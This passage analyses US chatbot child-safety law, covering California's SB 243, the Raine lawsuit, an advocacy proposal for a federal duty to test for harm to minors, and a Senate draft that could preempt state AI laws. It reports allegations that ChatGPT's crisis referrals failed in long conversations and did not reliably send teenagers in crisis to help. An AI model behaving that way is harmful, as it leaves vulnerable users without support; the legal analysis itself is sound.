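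SB 243's main strength is that a missing protocol is easy to prove. The case is harder when a protocol exists but fails in long conversations, as ChatGPT's referrals allegedly did in *Raine*. The law doesn't replace other claims, so a family could still argue that the company should have done more.

In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, because no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for it. Companies would show reasonable care by running child-safety evaluations and publishing the results. The group cites Common Sense Media, which in October rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably send teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legal duty would probably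 have led OpenAI to catch this problem before release.

OpenAI has measured its models' answers about self-harm since at least 2025, so a duty to test would add less than a duty to fix what the tests find. If the rule only required companies to publish their scores, a company could comply by reporting a bad one. The rule would require safety only if a court or regulator could treat a bad score as a breach.

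The Senate's September draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws. Government enforcement can stop a release before anyone is hurt, which a damages suit seldom does, but it would not by itself compensate victims.

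How much the states and victims would lose depends on the draft's wording. If it displaced only statutes written for AI, it might override SB 243 and AB 316 but leave ordinary negligence and product liability claims in place. If it displaced any state rule that imposes a duty on a model's design, it could end the claims in *Raine* and most of the design counts against OpenAI.
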